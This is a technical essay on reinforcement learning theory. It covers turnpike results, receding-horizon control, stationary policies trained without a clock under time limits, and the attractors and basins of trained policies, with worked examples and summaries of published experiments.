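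A trained controller is at best nearly optimal, so it matters whether a turnpike persists under small errors. Grüne's argument also covers any trajectory whose total cost is within a fixed amount of the optimum. For discrete-time systems that the controller can steer freely enough, strict dissipativity is equivalent to this stronger property. But an imperfect network usually loses a little at every step, so its total loss grows with T. If it loses η per step on average, the same addition shows only that, in long episodes, the share of time spent farther than ε from xᵉ is at most about η/α(ε). For the scalar example with η = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this bound is a tenth of all steps, so a controller with a small training error may still make regular excursions that never die out.

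### Planning again at every step

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, turns finite plans into a stationary policy. At each step the controller finds the best plan for the next k steps, applies only the first action, and then plans k steps ahead again. It always plans as if k steps remained, so the same state always leads to the same action, provided it breaks ties consistently. The method is popular because long plans are hard to compute and replanning lets the controller react to disturbances.

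In the scalar control example, this means repeating one of the rules from the backward recursion forever. One-step plans repel the state from zero, two-step plans make every state a fixed point, and plans of three or more steps attract the state to zero. From x = 1, the two-step planner incurs a loss of 2 at every step forever, although each plan is optimal over its own two steps. The total loss is about 4.33 for the three-step planner and about 4.238 for the four-step planner, while the minimum possible is about 4.236.

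A suitable terminal cost can make even a short plan stable. Grüne's condition is that, everywhere in the region where the plan may end, some action lowers the terminal cost by at least that step's cost minus ℓᵉ. A terminal cost of 9x² meets this condition in the scalar example, because the action u = −1.8x costs 4.24x² and lowers the terminal cost by 8.64x². With this terminal cost, a one-step planner multiplies the state by 0.2 at every step.

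Grüne shows that without a terminal cost, strict dissipativity generally ensures that the closed loop reaches a neighbourhood of xᵉ and stays in it, again under conditions on how easily the controller can steer the system. This neighbourhood shrinks as the plan gets longer, but the state may not converge to xᵉ itself. In his example with cost u², it stops short of zero. Under stronger assumptions on the cost, the state does converge once the plan is long enough. With discounting, the necessary length also depends on γ.

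Planning further ahead can lower an agent's average reward. In Puterman and Chan's model, an agent gets the best average, 2.86, if it plans one step ahead or at least three. If it plans two steps ahead, it stays in state 1 forever whenever it can, and its average falls to 2.67. The turnpike integer gives a safe planning length when we can compute it. *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon* (Iida and Mori, 1996) uses it for processes that stop at a random time with no upper limit, where backward induction has no last step to start from.

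### What the early rule can lose

When there are no ties, a turnpike theorem limits the number of steps on which the early rule and the best policy disagree, but not the share of the reward that depends on those steps. In the Last Moment problem, the early rule is to stay in state A. An agent that always follows this rule agrees with the best policy on every step except the last, but still loses the whole return.

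The loss is small in absolute terms, but it can be large relative to the total reward. If two policies agree until the last K steps, they give the same chance of being in each state at that point. Keeping the early rule for those K steps can then lose at most K times the difference between the largest and smallest one-step rewards. In the Last Moment problem this limit is 2, and the actual loss is 1. A loss of this size would hardly matter for a robot that earns reward at every step of a long run, but it may be all the available reward in a task where most steps give none.

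Receding-horizon control does not recover the reward either. With a planning length k of 2 or more, the agent plans at every step to wait and then jump at the end. It carries out only the first action before replanning, so it keeps waiting, and the jump is always k − 1 steps away. If the agent runs indefinitely, waiting is the right behaviour, since state B is a trap. A one-step planner jumps immediately and stays in B. Planning length therefore determines whether the stationary policy keeps the agent in A or moves it to B from the same starting state.

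## Stationary policies trained under a time limit

A receding-horizon controller has a stationary policy because it replans at every step. Most deployed networks have one simply because they never receive the number of steps left, k. The training time limit T again influences which policy results, but the calculation is different because a single policy must now cover every k from T down to 1.

### States that differ only in the time left

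A network that does not observe k receives the same input for (x, 300) and (x, 1). This is called state aliasing, where different states look identical to the agent. A decision problem in which observations do not determine the state is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Pardo and colleagues point out that every agent with a time limit but no clock faces a POMDP, even if it observes everything else.

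An agent that cannot observe the time remaining can only treat a timeout as a chance event, and the apparent chance depends on its own behaviour. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode visits that state T times and sees the episode end there once, so the chance of termination there appears to be 1/T. If the agent always leaves the starting state and never returns, the chance appears to be 0, even though the environment is the same. Learning algorithms rely on transition probabilities that do not depend on the policy, as in a fully observed Markov decision process.

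Suppose an agent spends an episode of T steps in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The state is worth k when k steps remain, so its average value over the episode is (T + 1)/2. Many algorithms estimate a value v by bootstrapping: they add the immediate reward to the current estimate for the next state, or add nothing if the episode has terminated. Without discounting, T − 1 of the updates in each episode have the target 1 + v, and the last has the target 1. The estimate settles where v = 1 + (1 − 1/T)v, so v = T. The agent therefore values the state at every step as if all T steps remained.

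More elaborate algorithms can get closer to the average, but no single number is right for every k. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with and without a clock on a simulated pole-balancing task with 1,000-step episodes. The agent with a clock quickly learned how the expected return falls as time runs out, while the agent without one slowly learned a constant.

In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan analysed aliasing in general, for discounted problems that never end. They proved that two standard bootstrapping algorithms, TD(0) and Q-learning, still converge when several states share an observation, provided the agent's behaviour stays fixed during learning. The values these algorithms converge to depend on how often that behaviour leads to each hidden state. In a fully observed problem, by contrast,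 Q-learning converges to the same values however the agent behaves, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

### The best stationary policy for T steps

Even a perfect learning algorithm would have to settle for the best rule available without a clock. Given T and a distribution μ of starting states, the best stationary policy for T steps is the rule π that maximises

J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T], starting from μ and using π at every step

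The rule may choose actions at random. If there are finitely many states and actions, J is a polynomial in the action probabilities, so some rule achieves the maximum. Backward induction may not find such a rule, because it chooses an action for each k separately, and here changing the rule at one k changes it at every k.

In the scalar control example, x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², take rules with a constant gain, u = −Kx, and write m = 2 − K for the number by which each step multiplies the state. From x = 1, the state after t steps is mᵗ and the push is (m − 2)mᵗ. The total cost is therefore

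J(m) = [1 + (2 − m)²] × [1 + m² + m⁴ + … + m^(2T−2)]

For T = 1 the second bracket is 1. The cheapest choice is m = 2, which means never pushing, at a cost of 1. For T = 2 the product is (5 − 4m + m²)(1 + m²), which multiplies out to

J(m) = 4 + (m − 1)⁴

The best multiplier is 1, which gives a cost of 4, compared with 3 for the time-indexed policy. For T = 3 the expression doesn't simplify as neatly, but a numerical search gives a multiplier of about 0.40 and a cost of about 4.22, compared with 4 for the time-indexed policy.

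| Time limit T | Best constant multiplier | Its cost from x = 1 | Time-indexed cost | Effect on nearby states if repeated forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | zero repels them |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | they stay where they are |
| 3 | 0.40 | 4.22 | 4 | zero attracts them |
| 4 | 0.39 | 4.234 | 4.2 | zero attracts them |
| 5 | 0.38 | 4.236 | 4.231 | zero attracts them |

Whether zero is repelling, neutral or attracting depends only on the training horizon. Using a stationary policy instead of a time-indexed one raises the cost by 33% at T = 2 but only 0.1% at T = 5, as expected for a problem with a turnpike. The best gain does not depend on the starting distribution here, because every cost is proportional to the square of the starting state.

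At T = 2, the score is also a very weak indicator of long-run behaviour. Multipliers of 0.7 and 1.3 both score 4.0081, within 0.3% of the minimum. After 20 steps from x = 1, the state is below 0.001 with the first multiplier and about 190 with the second. A training run that stops slightly short of the optimum could produce either multiplier.

These rules differ from those of the receding-horizon controller. The three-step planner multiplies the state by 0.5 because, in its plan, later pushes shrink relative to the state. A constant gain pushes in the same proportion at every step, including the last, where the push is wasted. Any remaining state therefore leads to a larger penalty later, so the best constant gain shrinks the state faster from the start.

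The restriction to a constant gain also matters. Suppose every two-step episode starts at exactly x = 1. A stationary rule that applies −0.99 at x = 1 and nothing at x = 1.01 has a cost of about 3.0002, almost as low as the time-indexed policy, because the state determines which step it is. A smooth rule cannot do this when the starting states are spread over a range, since nearby states then occur at both steps.

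### Random choice in place of a clock

In the Last Moment problem, an agent without a clock can do better than staying in place if its policy is stochastic. Pardo and colleagues write that the problem is impossible for such an agent to master for T > 1, and that the best feasible policy is to stay in place, but staying is best only among deterministic policies. Suppose the agent jumps with probability p at each step it spends in state A. With T = 2 and no discounting, a jump at the first step earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a jump at the second earns 1. The second case has probability (1 − p)p, so the expected return is p(1 − p), which reaches 0.25 at p = 1/2, while staying earns 0.

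For T ≥ 3, the claim holds even if the agent can randomise. The agent jumps at the first step with probability p, which loses at least 1. It can gain only by jumping at the last step, which earns 1 but has the smaller probability p(1 − p)^(T−1). Any p above zero therefore gives a negative expected return.

Singh and colleagues give an example in which randomising helps far more. Two states look identical to the agent. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns −R and leaves it where it is. The action that earns R differs between the states. A deterministic rule based on the observation always picks the same action, so it is right at most once. If R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the best such rule earns a discounted total of −8, choosing at random with equal probability earns 0 on average, and alternating between the actions earns at least 8.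 An agent that could tell the states apart would earn 10. To alternate, the agent needs to know only whether the step is odd or even.

The Queue of Cars task shows how the best amount of randomness can vary with T. Suppose a car is one slot from the exit, with the same probabilities as before. With two steps, the best fixed rule is always to overtake, which succeeds with probability 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a driver with a clock. With three steps, the best fixed rule is to overtake about half the time, which succeeds with probability 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the driver with a clock. With many steps, a driver following a fixed rule should almost always stay in the queue.

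The best stationary rule can also depend on where episodes start. In Puterman and Chan's two-state model with T = 2, suppose the agent always gambles in state 2 and moves out of state 1 with probability p. Its expected reward from state 1 is 5.8 + 2.8p − 1.6p², which reaches its maximum of 7.025 at p = 7/8. If episodes start in state 2, the agent can reach state 1 only when one step is left, so p = 1 is best. The time-indexed policy is optimal from both starting states and earns 7.4 from state 1. Singh and colleagues prove that under partial observability there may be no stationary policy that maximises the value of every observation at once. Changing only the distribution of starting states may therefore change the stationary rule that training should find.

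### How hard the best rule is to find

A stationary network without a clock has a memoryless policy, which means that it chooses each action from the current observation alone. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) recounts Littman's 1994 proof that deciding whether a POMDP has a deterministic memoryless policy that reaches a given score is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

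Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) sketch the proof in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. It starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". The proof builds a process that runs through the clauses in order. At each step the agent observes the name of a variable but not which clause it is in, and declares the variable true or false. If this satisfies the clause, the process moves to the next clause. Otherwise it moves to the next variable in the same clause, and the agent fails if there are none left. The agent earns 1 for getting through the whole list. A deterministic policy always gives the same answer for the same variable, so a deterministic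 policy that earns 1 is exactly an assignment that satisfies every clause.

This construction hides the clause rather than the time, but the result extends to time limits if the environment's rules may change during the episode, as Pardo and colleagues allow. The construction can be modified so that each clause takes exactly three steps, with a waiting state for clauses that the agent satisfies early. The step number then determines the clause, so only the time is hidden, and finding the best stationary policy remains NP-hard.

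The argument fails if the rules are the same at every step and the time limit only ends the episode, as is usual in robotics benchmarks. For stationary policies over a finite horizon in fully observed problems, Lusena and colleagues list only P-hardness, which does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

The problem remains hard when policies can choose actions at random. Vlassis and colleagues show that finding the best random memoryless policy is NP-hard in discounted problems without an end, even if the agent observes nothing and repeats one set of action probabilities forever. If that agent had to repeat a single action, we could find the best one by trying each in turn. Lusena and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best deterministic stationary score in every POMDP, or even a score that is at least average. They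 add that these are worst-case results, and that fast algorithms may do well on many problems. Researchers continue to look for such algorithms. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025), for example, adapts a classical dynamic-programming method to policies that use only recent observations.

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, recall that the finite-horizon problem can be solved in polynomial time if the agent observes both the state and the time. If parts of the state other than the time are hidden, finding the best policy based on the latest observation and the time is generally NP-complete, but that policy never needs to randomise. They show that it may need to randomise if one policy has to do well in the worst of several possible environments.

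### What gradient methods can guarantee

Most deep reinforcement learning ignores these worst cases and uses policy-gradient methods, which estimate how small changes to the policy's parameters would affect the expected score and then adjust the parameters in the direction that improves it. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows by example that with stationary policies this process can get stuck at a bad local optimum even if the available policies include an optimal one. The paper can rule out such local optima under much weaker conditions when the policy has a separate rule for each step, because changing the rule for one step leaves the others unchanged. The available rules must include the optimal ones, and training must also include starts with fewer than T steps left.

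Separate rules still affect one another during learning, since the value of an early action depends on what the agent does later. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Klein, Weissmann and Döring (2023) therefore train the rule for the last step first, until it is nearly optimal, then the rule for the step before it, and so on, as in backward induction. For policies with a separate parameter for every state, action and step, they prove that a number of training steps proportional to T³ is enough, compared with T⁵ if all the rules learn at once. These are upper bounds, and the T⁵ bound also contains a constant that may depend on T, so they don't prove that simultaneous training is slower in practice. In a small five-step example, though, training in reverse did better.

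Klein and colleagues note that one can also train a single stationary rule on a finite-horizon problem, but they don't pursue this because optimal policies "will only be stationary in trivial cases". That claim is too strong, since the scalar controller with a neutral terminal cost and Pardo and colleagues' grid are both nontrivial exceptions.

Later theoretical work also uses a separate policy for each step. *A policy gradient approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) trains one set of parameters per step, for problems that limit a second quantity besides reward. It reports good rewards in experiments, with the limit satisfied throughout, and considers the infinite-horizon algorithms it compares against unsuitable for such problems. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) claims to be the first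 to bound the training time of an exact natural policy gradient, a widely studied policy gradient variant, in finite-horizon problems with time-indexed policies. It notes that most earlier guarantees are for discounted infinite-horizon problems. The common practice of training one network with no clock input on a T-step score fits neither the finite-horizon theory, which uses time-indexed policies, nor the discounted theory, which assumes that problems have no end.

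### Experiments with and without a clock

Pardo and colleagues compared agents that differed only in whether they received the remaining time. Their simplest comparison used a small grid with three-step episodes, each starting in a random cell. One goal gave a reward of 50 and the other 20. Both agents learned from random actions, using Q-learning with γ = 0.99. The agent that received the remaining time kept a separate Q-table for each step and learned the optimal policy. The other agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time.

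The optimal policy here does not require a clock, so the error comes from the training. A cell next to the larger goal correctly gets the value 50 − 1 = 49. From any cell that is not next to a goal, the agent has one, two or three steps left, and in a third of cases the episode ends with its next move. Its estimate therefore settles at −1 plus two-thirds of the discounted value of the best neighbouring cell. This gives about 31 at two moves from the goal, 20 at three and 12 at four. An agent four moves away cannot reach the goal in three steps, so the correct value there is 0 unless the other goal is closer. Bootstrapping spreads the goal's value from cell to cell regardless of how much time is left.

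Pardo and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods avoid this leakage because they learn from the rewards of whole episodes. But in the Last Moment problem, an agent without a clock cannot stay for T − 1 steps and then jump, whichever learning method is used.

The experiments on the larger tasks used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm, with ten random seeds per task. In the full Queue of Cars, where the exit is nine slots from the start, the agent with a clock adapted to the time left, while the agent without one could only learn fixed probabilities of staying and overtaking at each position.

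They then ran PPO on 19 tasks from a standard collection of simulated robots, most with a limit of 1,000 steps, using discount factors of 0.99 and 1. The clock improved performance on several tasks and made training more stable. At γ = 0.99, agents with and without a clock often learned at the same pace at first, but then those without one stopped improving, for example on a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Pardo and colleagues explain that an agent early in training usually falls over long before the time limit. As it improves, it reaches the limit more often and then receives different returns from states that look the same. At γ = 1, the returns from an early and a late visit to the same state can differ by hundreds of steps of reward, and training without a clock often failed drastically.

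The effect on the policy itself is visible in Hopper, the one-legged robot. Without a clock, the agent did not learn the final dive. With γ = 1, it learned to stand still and collect the small reward for staying upright. This scores poorly over 300 steps, but the robot can sustain it for longer than a dive.

These comparisons do not show how much of the benefit comes from acting differently near the end. PPO trains two functions, a policy and an estimate of future reward that is used to evaluate the policy's actions. Pardo and colleagues gave the remaining time to both functions, so either could have produced the improvement. A researcher could instead give the remaining time only to the estimate of future reward, which is used only during training. The deployed policy would still be stationary, but training would no longer have to fit one value to states that differ only in the time left.

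### Why agents without a clock often do well

Many agents succeed without observing how much time is left, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The time limit may be so long that agents hardly ever reach it, as in Atari games with five-minute episodes. Or the agent may rarely meet the same state with different amounts of time left. This is true of pushing an object to a target once, because the early states don't come back, but not of a running robot, which passes through nearly the same posture in every stride. Agents may also use memory to make up for not observing the time.

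Discounting can also reduce the conflict. If an agent earns 1 per step in a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.99, the value with k steps left is 100(1 − 0.99ᵏ). This stays between 95 and 100 for the first 700 steps, so a constant estimate is nearly right for most of the episode. With γ = 1, the value falls steadily from 1,000 to 1, so any constant estimate is far off for much of the episode.

The turnpike results give another reason. When a time-indexed policy uses one rule for most of a long episode, knowing the time often helps the agent little. The Last Moment problem is an exception.

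Finally, a stationary policy can learn to dive at the end of a timed race if it observes a clue to the time, such as the distance covered. The dive then depends on distance instead of time, so a robot that starts further along the track, or runs faster than it did in training, will dive too early.

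## Fixed points, attractors and basins of a stationary policy

A robot that dives after a certain distance still follows the same rule at every step, so its closed-loop map f stays the same past the time limit T. Where a trajectory ends up therefore depends only on f and the starting state. Dynamical systems theory has exact terms for the possible outcomes, some of which are easy to confuse.

### Fixed, stable and attractive

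A fixed point of f is a state x* with f(x*) = x*. It is stable if trajectories stay as close to x* as we like, forever, provided they start close enough. Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020), in *Topological properties of basins of attraction*, call a point attractive if every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it. A fixed point that is stable and attractive is asymptotically stable.

The state 0 has a different combination of these properties in each of five closed loops:

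| Closed-loop map | Is 0 fixed? | Is 0 stable? | Is 0 attractive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = 2x | yes | no | no |
| x′ = x | yes | yes | no |
| x′ = 0.5x | yes | yes | yes |
| x′ = x + 0.5x(1 − x), on a circular dial | yes | no | yes |
| x′ = 0.5x, except that 0 goes to 1 | no | no | yes |

In the scalar control example, the best constant gain for two-step episodes produces the map x′ = x. If a small push moves the state, it stays where the push left it. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies these terms to policies as they change during training, notes that a fixed point that doesn't attract nearby states isn't necessarily unstable.

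The dial's marks run from 0 to 1 around a circle, so 0 and 1 are the same point. The dial only turns forwards, and it comes to rest at 0 from every starting point. But if someone nudges it from 0 to 0.01, it travels almost the whole way round before returning, so 0 is attractive but not stable.

In the last row, every trajectory converges to 0, but 0 is not a fixed point, because a trajectory that starts there moves away. Beise and Dias Da Cruz note that an attractive point of a continuous map must be a fixed point, but this map is discontinuous. Discontinuities are common in practice, because a network that picks the best-rated of a few actions can switch actions when the state changes slightly.

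### Cycles, attractors and basins

A limit cycle is a cycle that nearby trajectories approach. The crude thermostat that had no fixed point has a limit cycle, because the room settles into a repeating pattern of 32 temperatures. The map x′ = −x also has cycles, since it swaps 3 and −3 forever, as it does every nonzero number and its negative, but nearby trajectories do not approach them, so they are not limit cycles.

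An attractor may be a fixed point, a limit cycle or a larger set on which the motion never repeats. In each case f maps the set onto itself and nearby states approach it. Beise and Dias Da Cruz cite Milnor's 1985 discussion of how hard it is to give a sound general definition. For instance, the dial's resting point counts as an attractor only if the definition does not require stability.

The basin of an attractor is the set of all starts whose trajectories approach it. In the environment x′ = 2x + u, the policy u = −2x³/(1 + x²) gives

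x′ = 2x/(1 + x²)

Every positive starting state converges to 1 and every negative one to −1. The two basins meet at 0, a repelling fixed point.

Zelik (2022), in *Attractors. Then and Now*, defines a global attractor as a compact invariant set that attracts every bounded set of starting states as time goes to infinity. Here it is the whole interval from −1 to 1, including the repelling point 0. The two end points alone are not enough because states very close to 0 take arbitrarily long to move away, so no fixed number of steps brings all starting states near an end point. A state can therefore lie in the global attractor even if the system almost never visits it.

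### What the definitions take for granted

These terms all describe what happens when the same map is applied forever, so neither the policy nor the environment can change. The first thermostat's resting temperature depended on the weather, so if the weather keeps changing, the room has no resting temperature.

The state must also include everything that affects the next state. A pendulum can pass through the same angle at two speeds and go on to two different angles, so the current angle alone does not determine the next one. The agent does not need to observe the whole state. A controller that observes only the angle still defines a single map from each pair of angle and speed to the next pair. State aliasing may make such a controller perform badly, but its attractors are well defined.

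Finally, the process must be able to continue. Removing a time limit is easy, but when a simulator stops because a robot has fallen, there may be no next state. Researchers usually define the next state to be the same as the last one, which makes every such final state a fixed point.

### Every finite closed loop ends in a cycle

Suppose there are N states and f is deterministic. A trajectory of N steps contains N + 1 entries, counting the start, so some state must appear twice. Because f always sends a state to the same successor, the trajectory repeats after the second visit what it did after the first. Every trajectory therefore enters a cycle and stays in it. Each state has only one forward path, so it belongs to exactly one basin.

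An infinite state space may have no attractor. Under x′ = 2x, for example, every start except 0 goes to infinity. With finitely many states, every cycle counts as an attractor, even if no other state leads into it. This is because there is a smallest distance between different states, so "close enough to the cycle" can mean "on the cycle". Under a policy that never changes the state, each state is an attractor whose basin contains only that state.

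The argument does not depend on training, so an untrained policy has attractors too. Suppose a policy assigns one of four moves at random to each cell of an 8×8 grid, and moves off the grid leave the agent in place. On average, 8 edge cells keep the agent where it is forever, and 7 pairs of neighbouring cells send it back and forth. This gives an average of 15 attractors, not counting longer cycles.

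Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, measured this in neural networks. They trained agents to reach a goal in three small grids with obstacles. They ran each policy from many random starts and recorded where the runs ended. In the distribution of endpoints, they divided the combined height of the large peaks outside the goal by the height of the peak at the goal. The ratios fell from about 21, 516 and 83 before training to 0.44, 0.83 and 1.23 after 1,200 episodes. Many of the remaining peaks were places the agent was only passing through. When Nasir and Zenati restarted the agent at each peak and weighted the peaks by how often it failed to reach the goal, the ratios fell below 0.08.

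The existence of an attractor therefore doesn't show whether a policy has a goal. The attractor's location, the size of its basin and how the agent recovers from disturbances can help show this, especially when compared with the same measurements for an untrained network.

Training can also create attractors that its objective doesn't specify. Beise and Dias Da Cruz describe earlier experiments on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. When researchers repeatedly fed a trained autoencoder's output back into it, the results converged to one of the training examples, even though the training objective depended only on a single application of the network.

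### Functional graphs of trained agents

In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) computed every attractor and basin of a set of trained policies. The agents moved up, down, left or right on an open 8×8 grid, and a move off the grid left them in place. Each episode had a random start and goal, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a limit of 16 steps. A small network learned to rate each cell for each goal. After training, the agent always moved to the best-rated cell it could reach in one move, so each goal gave one deterministic map. The graph of this map, with an arrow from each cell to its successor, is called a functional graph.

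Dash trained 20 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each from every start to every goal. The mean success rate was 44%, and individual agents ranged from 26% to 67%. Success during training predicted test success poorly. One agent reached its goal in 49% of its last 100 training episodes but in only 26% of the tests, while another succeeded in 31% of those episodes and 59% of the tests. Training lasted only 500 episodes, with one update after each, so the low average may not be typical of longer training.

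The failures ended in spurious fixed points or in cycles away from the goal. Both can arise from a false peak, a cell that the network rates above the surrounding cells. At an edge, the agent can stay on the peak by pushing against the wall. In the interior, it has to step off and may then step straight back, forming a cycle of two cells. A longer cycle is possible only if some ratings are exactly equal, because the agent can always return to its previous cell and so never moves to a cell rated lower than that one.

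An agent can enter the goal only from a neighbouring cell, so Dash defines local goal support as the fraction of the goal's neighbours from which the agent's next move enters the goal. If local support is zero, no start can succeed, however long the agent runs. Dash also tested a looser rule, which predicts that a goal will be a failure, meaning that fewer than a quarter of starts succeed, whenever local support is 0.5 or less. In the main setting, 92.1% of the goals the rule flagged were failures (its precision), and it flagged 92.9% of all failures (its recall). Flagging every goal would have had a precision of about 52%, the share of all goals that were failures.

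High local support does not guarantee success. Dash found 34 cases in the main setting where all four neighbours led into the goal but fewer than three-quarters of the starts reached it. Their average success rate was 0.59, and the largest competing basin covered an average of 32% of the grid. Dash also varied the learning method, the choice of training goals, the grid size and the walls. Across all 7,760 graphs, 54% had a single competing attractor that captured at least half of the cells and more than the goal did. The goal captured at least three-quarters of the cells in only 17% of the graphs.

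### Eventual basins and finite-horizon success

Dash distinguishes the goal's basin from the finite-horizon success set, which is the set of starting states from which the agent reaches the goal within the step limit. Suppose the goal is in a corner of an 8×8 grid and the agent always takes a shortest path. The basin is the whole grid, but with a limit of 4 steps, only 14 of the 63 non-goal cells are in the success set. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the agent ends up in another attractor or that it runs out of steps.

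In Dash's experiments, capture accounts for nearly all the failures. The reported basin includes the goal cell and the success rate doesn't, but after correcting for this, the average basin and the average success set agree to within rounding at every level of local support in all five settings. So almost every start that would ever reach the goal did so within the limit.

The success set can also be larger than the basin of any attractor at the goal. If any arrival at the goal counts as success, an agent that passes through the goal and continues elsewhere has succeeded, even though the goal does not attract it. Dash's graphs exclude this case by convention.

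### The goal as an absorbing state

A state is absorbing if the process never leaves it. Dash treats the goal as absorbing when constructing the graphs, which makes it a fixed point of every policy, trained or not. Training episodes ended at the goal, so the agents never chose an action there and did not learn to stay. The four moves do not include staying put. On the open 8×8 grid, no policy can therefore make a fixed point of any of the 36 cells away from the edge.

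If we drop the convention, the agent steps from an interior goal to the neighbour it rates highest. If it then steps back, it alternates between the two cells forever, so the starts in the goal's basin end in this cycle. Otherwise it moves on to a cell that it rates above the goal and, unless there are ties, never returns. All the starts in the goal's basin then end in some other attractor. The agent always stays within one cell of an interior goal that has full local support, but it may leave one with partial support and not return.

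As Dash describes the method, the network learns a cell's value from what happens after the agent leaves that cell, and no training episode leaves the goal. The network must therefore extrapolate the goal's value, and the agent enters the goal from a neighbouring cell only if that value is high enough. This could explain why some goals have little local support.

An absorbing goal reasonably describes the task of a delivery robot whose work ends on arrival. But we can't use one to find out whether an agent left running would stay at its goal, because an absorbing goal keeps it there by definition. A task that rewards the agent at every step for balancing a pendulum avoids this problem, because the agent continues to act and learn at the target.

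### Random policies and environments

If the policy or the environment is random, the same starting state can lead to different trajectories. With finitely many states, recurrent classes take the place of attractors. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. Every finite process has at least one recurrent class and enters one with probability 1.

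Inside a recurrent class, the state may keep changing, but the fraction of time spent in each state converges. These fractions form an invariant distribution, meaning that if the present state is drawn from it, the next state has the same distribution. In Puterman and Chan's two-state model, an agent that always moves out of state 1 and gambles in state 2 spends 2/7 of its time in state 1 and 5/7 in state 2. The average rewards in the two states are 5 and 2, and weighting them by these shares gives the long-run average of 2.86 found earlier. If the agent lingers in state 1 instead, the shares become 2/3 and 1/3.

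A process can have an invariant distribution without approaching it. For example, a process that alternates between two states has an invariant distribution that gives each state probability one half, but if we know where it started, we can predict its state at every later step.

When transitions are random, a policy can lead from the same state to different attractors, each with some probability. In the Queue of Cars task without a time limit, a driver one slot from the exit who always overtakes reaches it with probability 0.8/0.9, or 89%, and otherwise crashes, so this starting state has no single basin under that policy. A driver who always stays in the queue eventually reaches the exit with certainty.

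A little randomness can also remove attractors. During training, Dash's agents chose a random move at least 5% of the time. If they did this forever on the open grid, a run of random moves would eventually take them to the goal from any cell. An absorbing goal would then be the only recurrent class, and every agent would reach it with probability 1, including the one that scored 0.26 in the tests. The traps would affect only how long an agent took to reach the goal.

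In continuous state spaces, steady noise usually prevents convergence to a point. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 added at each step, the state's distribution in the scalar loop x′ = 0.382x converges to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.08. With a multiplier of 1, the spread grows without limit and there is no invariant distribution. In the loop with attractors at 1 and −1, normal noise eventually carries the state across 0, so the two basins share one invariant distribution. If the noise is weak, the crossing may take far longer than anyone observes, and until then the original basins still predict well which attractor the state stays near.

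### Measurements in continuous control

Robot states vary continuously, so researchers cannot list them all. *Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into small boxes and simulates short trajectories from the corners of each box. It then draws arrows from each box to every box the system might reach, with a safety margin for the states between the corners. Groups of boxes that can all reach one another may contain recurrent behaviour, and those that lead to no other group contain the attractors.

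For a pendulum controller trained by reinforcement learning, this method found 98.5% of the target's basin, compared with 30.2% for an earlier neural-network method. Vieira and colleagues obtained the reference basin by running simulations from many starting states, ending each simulation when it reached the goal or after a long, fixed time, so the reference is strictly a finite-horizon success set.

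A trained car that arrives at its target facing the wrong way drives a loop to correct itself. With coarse boxes this loop looks like a permanent cycle, but the attractor shrinks when the boxes are finer. Two hand-designed controllers for the same car do not make the target an attractor, because the car cannot reverse and some trajectories that start close to the target leave the region under study. *MORALS* (2023) extends the method to robots with many state variables by first compressing the state into fewer dimensions.

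Simple sampling can cover larger regions with less computation. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested controllers for a pendulum on a cart from 80,979 starting states. The controller trained on a detailed model of the laboratory equipment stabilised the pendulum from a much larger region than one trained on a simplified linear model. The tests concentrated on the outer edge of the basin and assumed that starts near the target were stable if those around them were. This assumption is plausible but could fail, because a controller could bring the system close to the target from every distant start and then keep it in a small limit cycle, as the crude thermostat does.

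Nasir and Zenati also applied their peak measure to published policies for standard tasks. A pendulum policy had a single attractor, at the upright position. For a simulated lunar lander, the combined height of the peaks outside the landing pad was 3.9 times the height of the peak at the pad, and the lander did not escape when restarted from those outside peaks. Nasir and Zenati varied only the lander's starting position, with its speed and tilt set to zero, so the result covers a two-dimensional slice of an eight-dimensional state space.

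Even a policy with high reward may have no simple attractor. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained agents with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks and measured how fast tiny differences between trajectories grew. The average growth rate is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which is negative when nearby trajectories converge. SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Dreamer V3 gave slightly positive ones, and the pole kept moving within a small region of high reward.

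On the walking and running tasks, all three algorithms gave positive exponents. Dreamer V3 scored 973 out of 1,000 at keeping a two-legged walker upright, yet its exponent of 0.17 means that a small difference doubled about every four steps. Young and Pugeault conclude that these closed loops have chaotic attractors, which are bounded sets that trajectories approach but where neighbouring trajectories separate. A small disturbance may leave the reward high while making the robot's later posture unpredictable. In other runs, the total reward also changed substantially.

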